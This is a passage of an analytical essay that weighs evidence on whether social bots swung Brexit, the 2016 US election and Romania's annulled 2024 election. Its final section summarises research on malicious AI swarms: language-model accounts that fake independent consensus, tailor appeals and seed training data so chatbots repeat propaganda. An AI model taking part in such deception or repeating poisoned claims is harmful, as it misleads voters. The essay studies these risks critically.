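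### What the calculation assumes

The fourth step is the weakest. Regions with many Leave supporters produce many Leave tweets, so tweets can predict votes without causing any. Window posters would probably predict votes too, even though taking them down would not change the result. The calculation requires an estimate of how votes would change if only the tweets changed, and a comparison of regions cannot provide that.

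The second step assumes that people can respond to bots within ten minutes but that bots do not respond to people that quickly. Software can retweet somebody within seconds, and about half of the tweets from accounts labelled bots were retweets, so some of the activity attributed to bots in the model may have started with people. A dramatic event could also have prompted both bots and people to tweet.

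The estimate also depends on the choice of day. Tweets supporting Clinton surged in the last five days of the campaign, and the estimate uses only the day before the vote. Mother Jones points out that over the preceding two weeks the bots seemed to do more to keep up the number of pro-Trump tweets. A different day could have given a much smaller effect or one in Trump's favour, and there is no particular reason to think people vote according to the previous day's tweets.

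Gorodnichenko and colleagues are more cautious in the 2021 journal version. They conclude in the abstract that bots could increase political polarisation, whereas in the working paper's abstract they had written that bots could contribute to the vote outcomes. They also write in the main text that the data cannot establish causal effects "beyond reasonable doubt". They added a control for the number of news stories published in each interval, which hardly changed people's estimated response to bots.

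The vote estimates are still in the journal version, but in an appendix. They are now 1.12 points for Leave and 3.62 points, again in Clinton's favour. The Brexit figure fell because the estimated relationship between regional tweets and votes weakened from 0.85 (standard error 0.04) in the working paper to 0.51 (standard error 0.50) in another appendix of the journal version. The new estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Allowing for that uncertainty alone, the estimated contribution of bots could range from about 1 point against Leave to 3 points for it.

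The journal version also counts people who changed sides. It records a switch when somebody posts an original tweet for one side, retweets a bot from the other side, and then posts an original tweet for that other side. About 10 percent of the active accounts in the Brexit sample and 6 percent in the American sample did this at least once. These figures are not estimates of persuasion, even though they exceed the 3.9 percent that Wisconsin would have required. The study did not compare these accounts with people who had retweeted a human from the other side, and it counted switches in both directions.

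Some of the switches may reflect misclassified tweets rather than changes of opinion. The list of words used to identify Remain tweets included "remain", so a Leave supporter who wrote that Europe could not remain the same would have counted as supporting Remain.

An earlier claim about Russian trolls has a similar problem. A study of more than 700,000 tweets found that every 25,000 retweets of IRA accounts was associated with a rise of about 1 percent in Trump's poll numbers. Reason's *No, Russian Bots Didn't Cause Trump's Poll Numbers To Increase 1 Percent* (2019) argues that Republicans were uniting behind Trump as the election approached, which would have increased both his support and the audience for tweets praising him.

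The pattern of Trump's support doesn't suggest that social media had a large effect either. According to an article on VoxEU, his support was broadest among older, rural white voters without a college education, who are among the least likely to use social media actively. Social media could still have had a small effect on the voters who did use it.

### False majorities

Bots might also affect people by making one side look more popular than it is, even without persuading anyone. According to the spiral of silence theory, people who believe they are in the minority stop expressing their opinion, which makes their side look even smaller and silences more of its supporters.

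Suppose a woman posts about a referendum only when at least half of the posts she sees agree with her. She sees ten posts, five from each side, so she posts. If two bots each add a post for the other side, only five of the twelve posts agree with her, and she stays silent. Her friends then see one fewer post from her side, and some may fall silent too.

Björn Ross and colleagues simulated this process in 2019 with a network of artificial users. Stukal and Philippov (2022), in *Promoting a Leader or a Cause?*, summarise this and a similar study as finding that bots can change the apparent climate of opinion when they make up around 5 to 10 percent of the network. Because the simulated users follow rules the researchers gave them, the result shows that a small share of bots could have this effect but doesn't show that it has happened in any election.

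People who stop posting on social media can still vote as they intended, because the ballot is secret. An apparent majority would affect their votes only if it changed their preferences or made them think voting was pointless. The simulation of who speaks up does not test either effect.

Stukal and Philippov built their own simulation to see what happens when opponents also have bots. The simulation has two political leaders, ordinary users with positions between −1 and 1, and bots that follow one of the leaders. Users read as much of their feed as they have time for, and may retweet a post or follow its author. The researchers varied the number of bots and whether they posted, followed strangers, did both, or did neither.

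When only one leader had bots, those that both posted and followed strangers helped spread the leader's ideology. This benefit disappeared when both leaders had bots. In both cases, the bots reduced how often people retweeted the leader, perhaps because the bots' posts competed with the leader's for space in people's feeds. Both sides had bots in 2016, and Gorodnichenko and colleagues estimate that the tweets the bots generated for each side also largely cancelled out.

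### News coverage and turnout

Bots can reach people who never see their posts if they push a hashtag into a trending list or attract a journalist's attention. This indirect reach increases the share of voters exposed in the margin formula. If bots reached 1 percent of Wisconsin's voters directly but news coverage carried their message to 20 percent, the share of exposed voters who had to switch would fall from 38.5 percent to 1.9 percent.

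News coverage of a message spread by bots counts as an effect of the bots only if it would not have happened without them. Journalists might have reported the same rumour anyway, and people who learn of a message from a story exposing a bot campaign may be less likely to believe it. Hardly any studies of bots follow a message from automated accounts through the news to voters.

Bots may be more likely to affect turnout than to win over opponents, because most bots reach people who already agree with their messages. Encouraging a supporter to vote is easier than changing an opponent's mind, although it moves the margin by one vote instead of two. Bots can also discourage opponents from voting, as the IRA tried to do in 2016 by telling Black Americans not to vote for Clinton.

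Eady and colleagues used one voting measure that covered abstention, but it cannot isolate an effect on turnout because it grouped people who abstained with those who voted for a third party or the other main candidate. It would also have been a poor test of an effect limited to Black voters, who would have been a small part of the national sample of 1,496 people.

### Distrust caused by belief in bots

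People can lose trust in an election because they think bots decided it, whether or not the bots changed a single vote. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, studied the beliefs behind this kind of distrust. They asked participants to judge whether each of 20 social media profiles was a bot or a person, without telling them which answers were right. Participants answered the same questions about bots before and after the task:

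| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the share of accounts that are bots | 31.9% | 37.8% |
| Confidence in recognising bots (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Perceived influence of bots on other people (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Perceived influence of bots on oneself (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Share favouring the strictest regulation | 27.1% | 38.6% |

Even before the task, participants' average estimate of the share of bots was more than twice the 9 to 15 percent that researchers had estimated for Twitter in 2017. They also thought that bots influenced others much more than themselves, which helps explain how people can believe that bots swung an election without knowing anyone whose vote a bot changed. Confidence was almost useless as a guide to ability, and people who felt more confident after the task had done slightly worse at it.

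The experiment's main weakness is its lack of a control group. Answering the same questions twice could have changed participants' answers, and a task about spotting bots draws more attention to them than an ordinary feed does. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect of thinking about bots more than the effect of encountering them. Yan and colleagues warn that making people aware of the threat could worsen a "culture of distrust". They did not ask about trust in elections or test how long the changes lasted.

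Belief in bots could still plausibly damage trust in elections. Eady and colleagues suggest that doubts about the 2016 result may have made Americans more willing to accept claims of fraud in 2020. If so, exaggerated reports about bots would have contributed to this distrust, including reports that attributed 3.23 points to Trump's side when the researchers had attributed them to Clinton's.

### Romania's annulled election

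On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23 percent of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off was due. No other EU court had cancelled a national presidential election over an online campaign.

The court relied on intelligence reports that Romania's president had declassified two days earlier. The reports described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign. They also described payments to influencers, including $381,000 from one user. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The court ruled that undeclared money and the opaque use of digital technology had misled voters and given him an unfair advantage over the other candidates.

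According to the reports, the 25,000 accounts acted together, but that does not establish that they were bots. Later findings also suggested that not all the online activity that helped Georgescu came from a single foreign operation. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the influencer campaigns that helped him to a firm paid by the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The influencers were real people. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone and should set out their evidence precisely.

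The annulment, whether or not it was justified, does not show how many votes the accounts changed. The court judged whether the campaign had been lawful and fair. It could do so without estimating what the result would otherwise have been, because whether a candidate broke the rules and how many votes they gained are separate questions.

Georgescu finished the first round nearly 4 points ahead of the third-placed candidate, so the accounts would have had to win him about one in six of his votes to put him in the run-off. An effect that large is possible, because few voters had heard of him a few months before and his campaign depended heavily on TikTok. But the accounts' activity does not show how many of his voters saw their posts, or how many would have found him through genuine users.

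The repeat election in May 2025 doesn't settle the question either. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing, and another far-right candidate, George Simion, won the first round with about 41 percent before losing the run-off. Simion's result suggests that many voters wanted a candidate like Georgescu, but by then the annulment had become a campaign issue.

### Swarms of AI accounts

Evidence from 2016 may be of little use in judging operations that no longer need a person to write or schedule each post. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that language models could remove the limits that held back the IRA. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts pursue a shared goal but vary what they write, adapt to people's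 reactions, need little supervision and can work on several platforms.

The article's main concern is "synthetic consensus", in which accounts that seem to belong to independent people in different communities all express the same view. People partly judge an opinion by how many others hold it. Ten people who reach the same conclusion separately are better evidence than one person with ten accounts, but a reader cannot tell the two cases apart. A swarm of such accounts could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that get the best response.

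Under the margin formula, a swarm would have to raise the share of voters exposed, the share who switch, or both. Adding accounts would not be enough to raise the share exposed. The IRA's posts were concentrated in the feeds of a few users, mostly because of the accounts those users followed, so a larger operation in the same circles would mainly have sent more posts to the same people. A swarm would need to get into communities the IRA never reached. Schroeder and colleagues expect that AI agents could do this by mapping social networks and tailoring their appeals to each group.

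On the share who switch, the experiments on conversations with language models make it likely that some people who are willing to talk would be persuaded. It is unknown whether a swarm could hold enough of those conversations in a real campaign. The Chinese-linked accounts that Darren Linvill found posting about data centres had received no engagement, but researchers are more likely to find clumsy networks than well-run ones.

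Opponents could run swarms too. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could counter malicious ones, because outrage spreads more easily than civil argument and honest campaigners would refuse to impersonate people. These are good reasons not to expect truthful bots to fix the problem, but they do not apply when two dishonest campaigns each run a swarm. The effects of those swarms on the vote might largely cancel out, as they did in Stukal and Philippov's simulation. Even then, both swarms would make it harder for voters to find out what other people really think.

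The article's predictions are conditional, and it describes platform design, public scepticism and a return to trusted news outlets as things that could limit the harm. Some of the dangers it describes do not depend on changing votes. For example, thousands of accounts could harass a journalist or candidate out of public life with attacks that look like spontaneous criticism.

A swarm could also reach voters who never use social media, by filling the web with text that is later used to train language models. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that programs collecting training data will find them. Someone who asked a chatbot about a candidate could then receive the network's claims without seeing a bot's post, and a study of social media feeds would count that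 person as unexposed.
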